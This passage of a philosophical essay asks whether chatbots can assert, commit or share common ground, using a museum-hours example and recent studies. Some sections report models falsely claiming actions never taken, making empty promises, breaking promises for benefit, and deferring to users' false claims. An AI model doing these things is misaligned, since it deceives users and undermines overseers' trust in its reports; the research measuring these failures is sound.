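More intensive character training raised the readings by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62 percent of the time. The biggest shift, 0.28, came from "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. So a model's statements can differ from what it internally marks as true, which is necessary for a model to be able to break the belief norm. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be tracking something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

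The newest evidence comes from behaviour again. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models to judge whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments had turned out. For each of 500 cases per subject, they used 16 prompts. Three asked how probable something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, could account for all the answers about a case. For a decision *j*, their formula is

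logit Pr(*a*<sub>j</sub> = 1 | *z*) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> logit(*z*)

where *a*<sub>j</sub> = 1 means that the model takes the action, and logit(*z*) is ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). The numbers α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> describe how the model responds to that prompt. If α<sub>j</sub> is 0, the model is more likely than not to act once *z* passes 0.5, and β<sub>j</sub> determines how sharply it switches. At *z* = 0.7, it acts 70 percent of the time if β<sub>j</sub> is 1, but about 99 percent of the time if β<sub>j</sub> is 5.

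Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models were also more sensitive to wording, and often required higher confidence before acting if the prompt described the decision as a bet. The strongest model showed almost no sensitivity to wording.

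These results weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's case for relying mainly on internal evidence, at least for capable models. But the results cover only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept them all and still deny that the models have beliefs.

Another question is which system has the belief. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they had just written. A chatbot might therefore come to believe during one conversation that the museum is open, but not believe it in the next. It's also unclear whether a degree of belief of 0.7 is enough to satisfy the belief norm.

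### Moore's paradox in twelve models

A model could have beliefs without treating belief as a requirement for speaking. *Assertion and Belief*, an October 2026 study of Moore's paradox, tested whether models recognise that requirement in someone else. It gave 12 models sentences from a speaker called Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable to the models.

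In the study's next scenario, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which makes sense because she isn't asserting the part she read. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. The classroom setting alone didn't produce such large increases. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So most of the models seem to distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it out.

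To find out which norm the models apply, the study described 12 situations that differed in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. The models rated how likely she was to say each of four things. Most models' ratings fitted the belief norm best, although the K2 models' ratings fitted the justification norm just as well when those models reasoned first. The same models also rated how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said the Moorean sentence.

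The two sets of ratings often didn't match. In the skywalk case, where Robin's evidence and beliefs conflict, most models predicted that she wouldn't say the Moorean sentence. But when told that she had said such a sentence, they rated the same situation as a possible explanation. When the models used reasoning, mismatches like this occurred in 27 to 58 percent of the relevant situations, depending on the model family.

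The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 70 percent of the traces produced without any context, the models rejected the sentence by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or saying that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. The study concludes that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

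The mismatch may be less damaging than it looks, because people break norms. Someone who hears Robin say something improper might reasonably conclude that she has broken a norm. The evidence from the traces is stronger, although a trace doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

Either way, the study tested how models judge Robin, which may be weak evidence about their own statements. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared 14 models as judges and as producers of appropriate language. Many were considerably better at judging. Some, for example, could tell when an answer went along with a false assumption in a question, but usually went along with such assumptions themselves. A model could similarly judge that Robin shouldn't say what she doesn't believe and still say things it doesn't believe.

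### Answering only above a threshold

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They think models guess partly because of how developers test them. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

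They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula yields 3.) A model that is 70 percent sure that the museum is open should expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points for saying so, and would do better to admit that it doesn't know. One that is 80 percent sure should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

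This is a sensible rule for developers, but following it isn't enough to meet the knowledge norm. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, one in five will be false, and nobody can know something false. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because Ann's friend was 99.9999 percent sure about her ticket and still didn't know that it had lost. The risk of error also grows with the number of statements. If a chatbot makes ten independent statements about a museum, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 percent.

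The rule also requires a reliable *p*. A fine-tuned model may be overconfident, and semantic entropy, which measures how much its answers vary, doesn't detect errors the model makes consistently. If the museum's chatbot assigns a 95 percent probability to the museum opening on Mondays because most museums do, it will pass the threshold without any information about this museum.

### Verdicts that need a certificate

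Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that even a very reliable system needs more than confidence when the stakes are high, as in law, health or politics. He proposes that a system may say yes or no only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and explain what is missing.

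In his example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt in awarding oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, that the secretary received a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange for favourable terms. Early records show only that the benefit was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, and no official body has found that it was part of an exchange, so the chatbot must answer "Undetermined". Later, a congressional committee finds that there was an exchange, and better records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. Once the other requirements are met, the chatbot may say that he was corrupt. A citizen who accepts all the evidence can still ask who chose the $500,000 cut-off and why.

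This standard is stricter than the knowledge norm or Lackey's rule. Someone might know from indirect evidence that a bribe was paid without knowing which payment it was, but Jülich's chatbot would have to identify the payment. A certificate still doesn't guarantee knowledge, because if the secretary's allies controlled the committee, its finding could meet the declared standard and be false.

Jülich defends the higher standard by pointing out that a journalist who gets a story wrong can lose her reputation or face a lawsuit, whereas a machine's verdict may have nobody clearly responsible for it. Even if the company accepts blame for a verdict afterwards, that doesn't give citizens any grounds to believe it now, and many of them will never check it or hear about a correction.

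He also argues that a third answer like this is unavoidable. A system that could give a certified yes or no in every case would be a procedure for settling every question in its scope, and no such procedure exists for many public controversies. Without "Undetermined", the system would have to give verdicts it couldn't support, treat a lack of proof as disproof, or refuse hard cases.

The rule has considerable drawbacks, most of which Jülich acknowledges. Checking certificates takes time and money, and the system will leave many questions unanswered, including urgent ones, as when a benefits office has to decide a claim by a legal deadline. People with incomplete official records may get "Undetermined" more often and face longer delays. The system may never clearly deny that an innocent official took bribes, because that would require ruling out every possible bribe, and a permanent "Undetermined"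 beside his name could look suspicious. Jülich suggests listing specific allegations separately so that evidence can refute them one at a time.

He also leaves a technical problem unsolved. Before a system can look for a certificate, it has to identify exactly what a freely written sentence claims. He suggests restricting early systems to fixed templates, which would give up much of what makes chatbots useful.

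None of this would be worth doing for museum hours. A visitor could check most of what he needs with a link to the museum's page and the date it was last updated.

### What people expect of chatbots

These proposals concern the norms that chatbots *should* meet. NIHAI, a European project led by the philosopher Markus Kneer, is investigating whether people actually hold chatbots to the same norms as human speakers. According to HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary of the project, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that people judge AI and humans by different moral standards. When a decision involved a hard trade-off, people were more inclined to want fairness from an AI system than from a human, even if this reduced the overall benefit.

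That finding is about moral decisions, and people could still expect the same honesty and care from a chatbot as from a clerk. The project's studies comparing norms of assertion for chatbots and humans are still in preparation.

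## Whether a chatbot can commit itself to a claim

A clerk who tells a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays is responsible for that claim, whether or not she followed the norms of assertion when she made it. According to commitment theories, her words count as an assertion because she takes on this responsibility. On these theories, a chatbot asserts that the museum is open only if it can take on the same responsibility.

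### Keeping a record

The word "commitment" can suggest a state of mind, such as a resolve to stand by what one has said. The philosopher Douglas Walton contrasts this with the view that we infer a person's commitments from what she says and does in dealing with others. He attributes the second view to Charles Hamblin, who in 1970 proposed studying arguments as games with strict rules. Each player has a commitment store, a list of the statements she is on record as accepting. The list can be inconsistent and can include statements she doesn't believe. The rules determine which moves add or remove an entry.

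Here is how the museum chatbot might fare in a game of this kind:

| Move | What happens | The chatbot's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot says that the museum is open on Mondays | Open on Mondays |
| Challenge | The visitor asks how it knows | Open on Mondays, with a reason now due |
| Reason | The chatbot cites the museum's web page | Open on Mondays; the page lists Monday hours |
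| Correction | The visitor says that the page is old and the sign on the door says "Closed Mondays" | Unchanged, with an answer now due |
| Retraction | The chatbot withdraws its claim and accepts what the sign says | Closed on Mondays; the page lists Monday hours |

A chatbot can make all these moves, so it can have commitments in Hamblin's sense. But one could keep the same kind of list for a parrot. The list shows a player's obligations only if the rules already bind that player.

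Robert Brandom thinks of conversation as scorekeeping, in which each participant keeps track of what the others are committed to and entitled to say. He treats a commitment as a social status, like being married or in debt. In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom says that such statuses are "creatures of the practical attitudes" of a linguistic community, meaning that people create commitments by treating one another as committed.

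A commitment of this kind also covers what follows from the claim, which Hamblin's store doesn't automatically include. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that France is a sovereign country or that Paris is a city in France.

### When the record is empty again

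An hour after the retraction, a second visitor opens a new conversation and asks about Mondays. The text the model now processes contains neither the earlier claim nor the retraction, so the model repeats the mistake, as in Leighton's example about the capital of Australia. The new conversation began with an empty store, so the repeated claim contradicts nothing recorded there.

Suppose the first visitor never challenged the answer, found the museum closed on Monday, and now writes in a new conversation that the chatbot told him it would be open. A clerk who had forgotten him could ask her colleagues, but the chatbot has only his word for it and might apologise just as readily if he had made it up. The museum may have a log of the first conversation, but then the museum is keeping the record and can be held to what the chatbot said.

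### Who keeps score

According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a model's outputs enter into human scorekeeping, but the model doesn't keep score itself. Whether that rules out commitment depends on what kind of status a commitment is. A baby can own a house without understanding ownership, because other people maintain the register, but she can't sign a contract, because a party to a contract has to undertake something. Assertoric commitment seems closer to the contract, since a speaker who is committed to a claim must respond when challenged.

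*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes participating in norms from being used by people within a norm-governed practice. It holds that commitments are normative states that require a conscious agent, and that a model which outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment it is prepared to defend. But chatbots will defend almost anything, so the argument has to rest on whether the chatbot is responsible for the claim rather than on whether it is prepared to defend it.

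Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that producing defences isn't enough to commit a model to a claim. He draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. Adults teach children to follow rules by treating them as answerable for what they say. Fine-tuning also involves correction, but he thinks it leaves a model with statistical patterns rather than a grasp of what counts as a reason for what. He calls the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the outward form of assertions but carry no commitment. He also denies that models are partway to asserting, because he thinks they respond to a different kind of norm.

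Sambrotta is right that behaviour alone can't establish a status. A man who sends his neighbour $100 a month may be repaying a loan or giving her presents, and the payments look the same. If he owes her money and never pays, he is still in debt. But the statistical nature of a model's training doesn't settle whether the model can commit itself to a claim. If a community creates commitments by treating its members as committed, it's not obvious why the mechanism inside a member should matter, any more than the details of a child's brain do.

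A chatbot's behaviour can still bear on whether it makes sense to treat it as committed to what it says. Only an appointment makes someone a club's treasurer, but the club has good reason to check first whether she can add. Tests of whether models stand by what they say, take back mistakes and keep promises might be useful in the same way. Cappelen and Dever recommend asking, for each proposed norm of assertion, whether a machine-learning system could follow it. They note that this requires an account of what following a norm is.

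### Descriptive function and sanctionability

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. It must produce outputs with a descriptive function, roughly that of saying how things are. It must also be open to sanction by the agents it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

Models that have only been pretrained fail the descriptive requirement, since their outputs need only be probable. A model may meet it if developers have fine-tuned it for correctness or for "groundedness" (keeping to what its sources support). The museum's chatbot could well be such a model.

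The sanction that Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne set out the account, a speaker is sanctionable only if:

- others keep track of its credibility
- it is sensitive to the fact that they do
- losing credibility is bad for it

People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since human judgments of their credibility shape them during fine-tuning. But they think chatbots fail the last condition, because nothing can be bad for something that has no interests. To have interests, a chatbot would probably need to be conscious or to care about some feature of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that chatbots as of April 2024, when the journal accepted their paper, meet either requirement.

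They may be too generous about sensitivity. Raters shaped the model before the visitor arrived, and his own loss of trust normally doesn't affect it. The chatbot does respond if he complains, but only within that conversation. By contrast, the museum meets all three conditions with respect to this visitor. He can write a bad review, the staff may read it, and a reputation for giving out wrong hours would drive visitors away.

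### The thermometer with a complaints button

Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after users press its complaint button enough times. Its users keep track of its credibility and it responds to their assessments, but it seems implausible that pressing the button sanctions it. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a speaker can be sanctioned only if it also has interests that losing credibility would harm.

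Williams and Bayne instead take the chatbot's mixed result on the three conditions as a sign of proto-assertion. The thermometer, as they point out, lacks much else besides interests, so the example doesn't isolate the role of interests. Isolating it would require giving an instrument interests and changing nothing else.

A sniffer dog comes close to meeting Butlin and Viebahn's requirements for assertion. It sits down beside bags that contain drugs, and the function of its sitting is to show where the drugs are. Its handlers keep count of its mistakes, it notices whether they are pleased, and if it loses their trust, it gets fewer treats and outings. Even so, many people would hesitate to say that the dog *asserts* that there are drugs in the bag. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, because they needn't claim that their requirements are sufficient. But the example suggests that having something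 to lose isn't the main difference between the clerk and the thermometer.

Having something to lose could still be necessary for commitment. Testing this would require a speaker with nothing to lose, and such people are surprisingly hard to find. Even a young child is plainly worse off if her parents no longer believe her when she says her stomach hurts, although Williams and Bayne say that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for young children. Because practically every human speaker meets the condition, human cases don't refute it, but they don't give it much support either.

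One reason to require that a speaker have something to lose is that the risk makes her careful, which protects her hearers. With a chatbot, the developer and the deployer have something to lose, and they can respond by improving the system, which may protect users nearly as well. If so, the requirement needs a justification other than protection, such as the idea that a hearer is entitled to hold the speaker herself to account.

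### Memory and further training

Suppose the museum gives its chatbot a memory that lasts across conversations with all its visitors. When the first visitor points out the mistake about the hours, the chatbot saves its claim and the correction. As long as the museum guards against false corrections, the second visitor gets the right answer, and anyone who comes back to complain can get a proper retraction. The chatbot now has a record of its claims, which makes it far more practical to treat it as committed to them. The problem of interests remains, because the record doesn't give the chatbot anything to lose.

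Schlangen considers the suggestion that a named model such as Claude suffers consequences when people stop using it or its developer retrains it. He replies that this gives "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". The visitor who stood outside a locked museum can't hold the chatbot accountable for the sentence that sent him there. Retraining changes the model itself, much as recalibration changes the thermometer, but it is a penalty only if the model already has interests that retraining damages.

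Training could conceivably produce those interests. A system that pursued a goal over many weeks and needed people's cooperation would do worse if they stopped believing it. Whether that would be bad *for the system* depends on whether pursuing a goal counts as caring about it. If it always does, a thermostat cares about room temperature. Williams and Bayne note that Butlin and Viebahn don't explain what interests are, so it is unclear whether such a system would pass their test.

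### Standing by a true statement

A chatbot that drops its claims whenever someone objects isn't much use. Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, tested how much a model's verdict on a statement changes with what the user says about it. They took 2,000 statements that a fact-checking dataset lists as supported by evidence and gave them to seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model saw every statement in three versions, in which the user said he knew it was correct, knew it was incorrect, or didn't know. In the first two versions, the model had to agree or disagree. In the third, it had to judge the statement true or false. It also had to say how confident it was each time.

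OpenAI's o3-mini was over 35 percent more accurate when the user endorsed the statement than in the neutral version, and nearly 30 percent less accurate when the user denied it. Most of the other models shifted in the same directions. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was more accurate under both framings. The gap between Claude's stated confidence and its accuracy varied by only about 15 percentage points across the three versions, compared with about 68 for o3-mini.

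Oddly, most models were more likely to give the same verdict under both framings when they had got the fact wrong in the neutral version. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know less are more certain. The pattern may instead arise because every statement in the test was true. A model that tends to call unfamiliar statements true would appear to know them in the neutral version, then change its verdict when the user denied them.

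The test also doesn't quite measure whether models stand by their claims. Each prompt began a new conversation, so the model had no earlier claim to defend or retract. Its verdict varied between conversations depending on what the user said first, which is a good reason to trust the verdict less. But some deference to the user is reasonable, because a person's claim to know something is evidence, though often weak. A clerk should reconsider, for example, if a visitor says he knows the museum is closed. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

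### Promises that nothing can keep

Suppose the museum's chatbot tells a visitor "I'll let you know if our Monday hours change." If it runs only when a user writes to it, nobody will let him know. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises like this. They represent a commitment as

*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

which means that *x* owes *y* the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time δ, unless ρ releases *x* from it. Here *x* is the chatbot, *y* is the visitor, φ is a change in the hours, and α is telling him. A promise to act after the current reply is an *empty commitment* if nothing in the system's tools or set-up could carry it out. Finding out whether someone broke an ordinary promise means waiting, but one can tell that a promise is empty as soon as the system makes it.

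A promise can be empty because the system lacks the means to keep it, as when a chatbot with no email tool offers to email a summary. The system may also not be running at the right time, or the promise may depend on a colleague the system can't contact. Tang and colleagues also count related failures in which a system says "Reminder set" when it has set nothing, or promises something it could do but doesn't use the tool needed to do it.

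They wrote or collected 293 requests, such as one to remember a shellfish allergy for next time, and gave them to four fairly small open-weight models. The table shows how often the replies failed when the models acted as general assistants and weren't told what they could do between messages.

| What the model had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and document search | 32.8% |
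| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to refer requests to staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2 percent of their replies contained an empty promise and 8.7 percent reported an action that had never happened. Even with functioning memory, the models falsely claimed in 10.4 percent of replies to have saved something, so the museum couldn't be sure that a chatbot with a lasting record would save its corrections there.

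Telling the models plainly that they ran only when a user wrote to them cut failures to 25.0 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions removed more failures, but also made the models refuse to set reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones cut failures by 42.5 percentage points when the models had no tools. The same checker flagged the replies and scored the results, so that figure may overstate the method's benefit.

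A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4 percent of replies without tools and never falsely reported an action in 5,860 replies. It also judged the replies, including its own. Tang and colleagues compared its judgments of the smaller models with human labels and found that it often counted an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. After allowing for all such errors, they estimated that the smaller models failed in at least 31.5 percent of replies without tools. The rate also depends on the requests, more than half of which came from hand-written templates. Real voice-assistant commands led to failures in 26.2 percent of replies, a count that also included models acting as customer-support agents.

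A speaker who makes an empty promise can still be committed by it. A builder with no bricks who promises a wall by Friday still owes his customer something when Friday comes. GPT-6.1 Sol's much better record doesn't show that it is committed, either. It avoided failure mainly by saying what it couldn't do, in 81.6 percent of its replies without tools, and a system that never promised anything would have a perfect record. A model may also break a promise it is able to keep. Tang and colleagues cite research by Shi and others (2026) in which frontier models broke public promises when they benefited from doing so.

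The idea of an empty commitment also applies to ordinary assertions, because anyone who asserts something commits to withdrawing it if it proves false. A museum chatbot with no memory can withdraw a claim only until the conversation ends. After that, it can't withdraw what it told a visitor, even if he comes back and asks it to. The museum still can if it has kept the log and the visitor's contact details.

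## What a chatbot's statement adds to shared information in a conversation

People in a conversation normally rely on a claim once it has been made, unless somebody disputes or withdraws it. For example, a visitor who has read that a museum is open on Mondays may next ask about tickets. Robert Stalnaker's theory describes assertion by this effect, without mentioning norms or commitments. Chatbots may still not satisfy the theory, because it requires the parties to have an awareness of each other that chatbots may lack.

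### How an assertion narrows the possibilities

Stalnaker uses the term "context set" for the possibilities that the shared information leaves open. Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion* quotes him describing them as the "live options" of the conversation. An assertion is only a proposal to drop some of them, so if the visitor objects that the sign on the door reads "Closed", all four possibilities about Monday hours and entry fees remain. The table shows what happens if the visitor doesn't object.

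| Possibility | At the start | He accepts "open on Mondays" | He also accepts "entry is free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, free | Live | Live | Live |
| Open, paid | Live | Live | Out |
| Closed, free | Live | Out | Out |
| Closed, paid | Live | Out | Out |

One of Stalnaker's principles is that an assertion should be true in some but not all of the live options. Once the visitor has accepted that the museum is open on Mondays, telling him so again rules out none of the options that remain.

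Speakers can also add information without asserting it. In an example from Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob learns that Alice has a sister, though she took this for granted rather than asserting it. Philosophers call Bob's adjustment "accommodation". A chatbot that writes "On Mondays the café closes at four" could similarly lead a visitor to accept that the museum is open on Mondays.

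### Acceptance and mutual awareness

For Stalnaker, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the man's glass contains Perrier, but he may let the mistake pass because he can tell whom she means.

This distinction seems to help the case that chatbots can accept things. If a visitor writes "Assume I have a student card", a chatbot can work out the ticket price on that basis, whether or not it believes anything. If acceptance requires nothing more, a chatbot can accept things. It isn't clear how to test for anything more, even in people. In *The Limits of Acceptance*, Keiser (2020) argues that Stalnaker's followers have yet to give a clear, non-circular way to check their theory's predictions in controversial cases.

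Two parties can accept the same thing without its being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she'll be in town tomorrow. Both now know this, but neither knows that the other does. If she had emailed them jointly, it would have been common ground between them. The same set of possibilities could represent what they know in both cases, so common ground must involve more than that set.

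Stalnaker's 2002 definition supplies what is missing. A proposition is common ground in a group if:

- everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation
- everyone believes that everyone accepts it
- everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on

Only the first condition can be met without belief. People may pretend that a man is drinking a martini, but they can't use the pretence to communicate unless they actually believe the others are going along with it. A chatbot that accepted things but had no beliefs would therefore fail the second condition.

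"And so on" is controversial because it seems to require infinitely many beliefs. Some philosophers require only three levels of belief. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead uses a statement that refers to itself. If Ken and Maggy have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon, each believes that they both expect to meet there and that they both believe this very statement. These versions demand less of human minds, but they still require each party to believe something about the other.

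### Connolly's problem

Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* describes a tension between two conjectures about the systems of 2023. The first is that chatbots are complex machines for calculating probabilities, and nothing in their design justifies attributing intentions, beliefs or knowledge to them. The second is that they can sustain sophisticated conversations with people. If both are true, any theory of conversation that relies on speakers' beliefs or intentions needs further work. Connolly mentions Stalnaker's theory as one example, but his main example is Grice's theory of implicature, which explains how speakers suggest things without saying them.

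Someone who comes out of a long film and says "I was delighted when the credits started rolling!" suggests that he didn't enjoy it. On Grice's theory, he implicates this only if his hearer supposes that he believes it. Connolly tried a similar remark on a chatbot, which responded as if he had given a negative opinion of the film. But if the chatbot can't suppose anything, Connolly implicated nothing, though he would have if he had said the same words to a friend. A chatbot's lack of beliefs would then limit what *people* can do when they talk to it. By the same reasoning, a visitor who tells a chatbot that he is a student can't make this common ground, however well the chatbot uses the information.

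Connolly considers several responses without settling on one. Someone could reject the first conjecture and say that chatbots do something functionally like believing. This seems reasonable, since describing how a machine calculates doesn't by itself rule out beliefs, any more than describing neurons does. Later research on belief-like states gives this response some support. But common ground requires beliefs about what the user accepts, and the evidence that chatbots have those is largely the disputed evidence about whether they have a theory of mind.

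Someone could instead deny that chatbots really converse. Connolly doubts that chatbots' words are meaningless, because then roughly half of an apparently sensible conversation would have no content. He finds it more promising to say that users make believe that chatbots are speakers.

The remaining option is to keep both conjectures and change the theory, perhaps by replacing intentions with Green and Michel's objectives. Connolly points out that these objectives don't involve the hearer recognizing them, so they don't yet explain implicature. They don't yet explain common ground either, because every condition for it after the first concerns the other party's attitudes.

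### Transcripts and stored memories

A model's context window is the text it can process at once. In a short conversation, it contains everything both parties have said, but it differs from their common ground because it also contains the museum's standing instructions, which the visitor hasn't seen. It also records what the parties said rather than what they accepted. If the visitor rejects the claim that the museum is open, both the claim and his objection stay in the text.

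The text of a very long conversation may exceed the chatbot's context window, a problem that *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025) calls context window overflow. The visitor might then scroll up to an answer that no longer influences the chatbot's replies. A stored memory might help, but *Frame of Reference* (2026) warns that a system may acknowledge something plausibly and still fail to use it later.

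*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can tell what a user has agreed to. In one example, an assistant tells a user it could decline future sales pitches without asking him first. In one version the user accepts, and in another he moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

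The researchers built 160 scenarios into histories of 18 conversations each. An agent got credit for a pair of cases only if it handled both correctly. The best combinations of model and memory system did so in 23 percent of pairs, while choosing at random between acting and asking would have succeeded in 25 percent. Models given the full history instead of a memory system scored only 3 to 14 percent, so the loss of relevant words from memory doesn't fully explain the failures.

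Reminding the agents of their own proposals could make matters worse. One memory system raised the share of ignored proposals that a Qwen model carried out from 26 to 53 percent. Noting whether the user had accepted each proposal raised the Qwen model's score on the paired cases from 9 to 34 percent and a DeepSeek model's from 7 to 41 percent, but a Gemini model's score stayed near zero. These were all lightweight models, and larger ones may do better.

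The test is about permission, though, and silence can signal acceptance of a claim without giving permission. In Stalnaker's theory, a hearer who doesn't object to an assertion accepts it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly lists moving on among the ways people show that they have understood. A visitor who reads "open on Mondays" and then asks about parking has probably accepted the answer, but a user who ignores an offer to reject his mail hasn't authorised anything. An agent could therefore do badly on this test and still keep track of ordinary claims. To do so, it would need to distinguish claims the user had let stand from those he had disputed.

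### Whether models take up what users tell them

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied how the wording of a user's statement affects what models do with it. They gave 18 fairly small open-weight models false statements, such as the claim that London is the capital of France, in 19 different styles. They then asked whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. A model counted as following the user only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris. The researchers tested each model only on facts it had got right without the false statement.

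Emotional appeals, appeals to authority and commands such as "Don't forget that the capital of France is London" were consistently more persuasive than other styles. Hedged statements, such as that the capital *might* be London, were less persuasive. Presupposing the falsehood in a question or an aside wasn't consistently more or less persuasive than other styles. Most models followed false statements less often after fine-tuning. Larger Llama and Gemma models also followed them less often than smaller ones, while Qwen models tended to follow them at every size.

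The hedging result fits Stalnaker's theory, since someone who says the capital might be London isn't proposing to rule out Paris. The success of emotional appeals is harder to defend as a sensible response to new information.

But the test doesn't distinguish acceptance from belief. Some statements began with "Suppose", and a person might well answer yes to London just to play along. A model that sticks to Paris isn't failing to keep track of the conversation either, because hearers can reject what they are told. Ideally the model would say that it disagreed, but the researchers counted only yes-or-no answers.

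A chatbot can help a user's mistake become shared information by not correcting it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions, notes that false presuppositions can easily establish misinformation in the common ground. Suppose a museum is closed on Mondays and a visitor asks its chatbot, "Where should I park when I come on Monday?" If the chatbot only gives directions to the car park, it has said nothing false, but it has given the visitor good reason to think that the museum will be open.

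### Whether models check that users have understood

People in conversation also look for evidence that they have understood each other, for example by asking for clarification or acknowledging what someone has said. Psychologists call this grounding. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were 77.5 percent less likely than people to do this, and often assumed common ground instead. The comparison is old by the standards of the field, but *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) still relies on it.

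Newer evidence also points to a difference. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) had pairs match objects that have no obvious names, over several rounds. In its illustration of how people do this, the partners try several descriptions in the first two rounds and settle on a shorter one by the third. As the title indicates, models that process both images and text grounded differently from people.

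Asking more clarifying questions wouldn't make a chatbot's answers true. *Is That Clear?* points out that these questions may make users feel understood even if the information they get is wrong. Suppose a visitor asks for the museum's hours and the chatbot replies, "Do you mean the science museum or the art museum?" The visitor now has some evidence that the chatbot will answer about the right museum, but no evidence that it knows the hours.

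### The goat and the one-sided record

Information can become common ground without anyone asserting it. In Stalnaker's best-known example, a goat walks into the room during a conversation. Everyone sees it and sees that the others have seen it, so its presence immediately becomes common ground. His 2002 paper instead describes two people sitting together who see the lights go out in a power cut. Both take it for granted that a power cut stops the clocks, so it becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped.

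A chatbot's answer can work in the same way. Suppose two friends are looking at one phone when "The museum is open on Mondays" appears on it. Each sees that the other has read it, and both take it for granted that such answers are usually right, so they rule out the two possibilities in which the museum is closed. This is common ground in the full sense, but only between the friends, and the chatbot's role is the same as the goat's. So the fact that a chatbot's output narrows the possibilities doesn't show that the chatbot has asserted anything. It doesn't show that the chatbot hasn't, either, because a clerk's assertion is also an event that everyone present notices.

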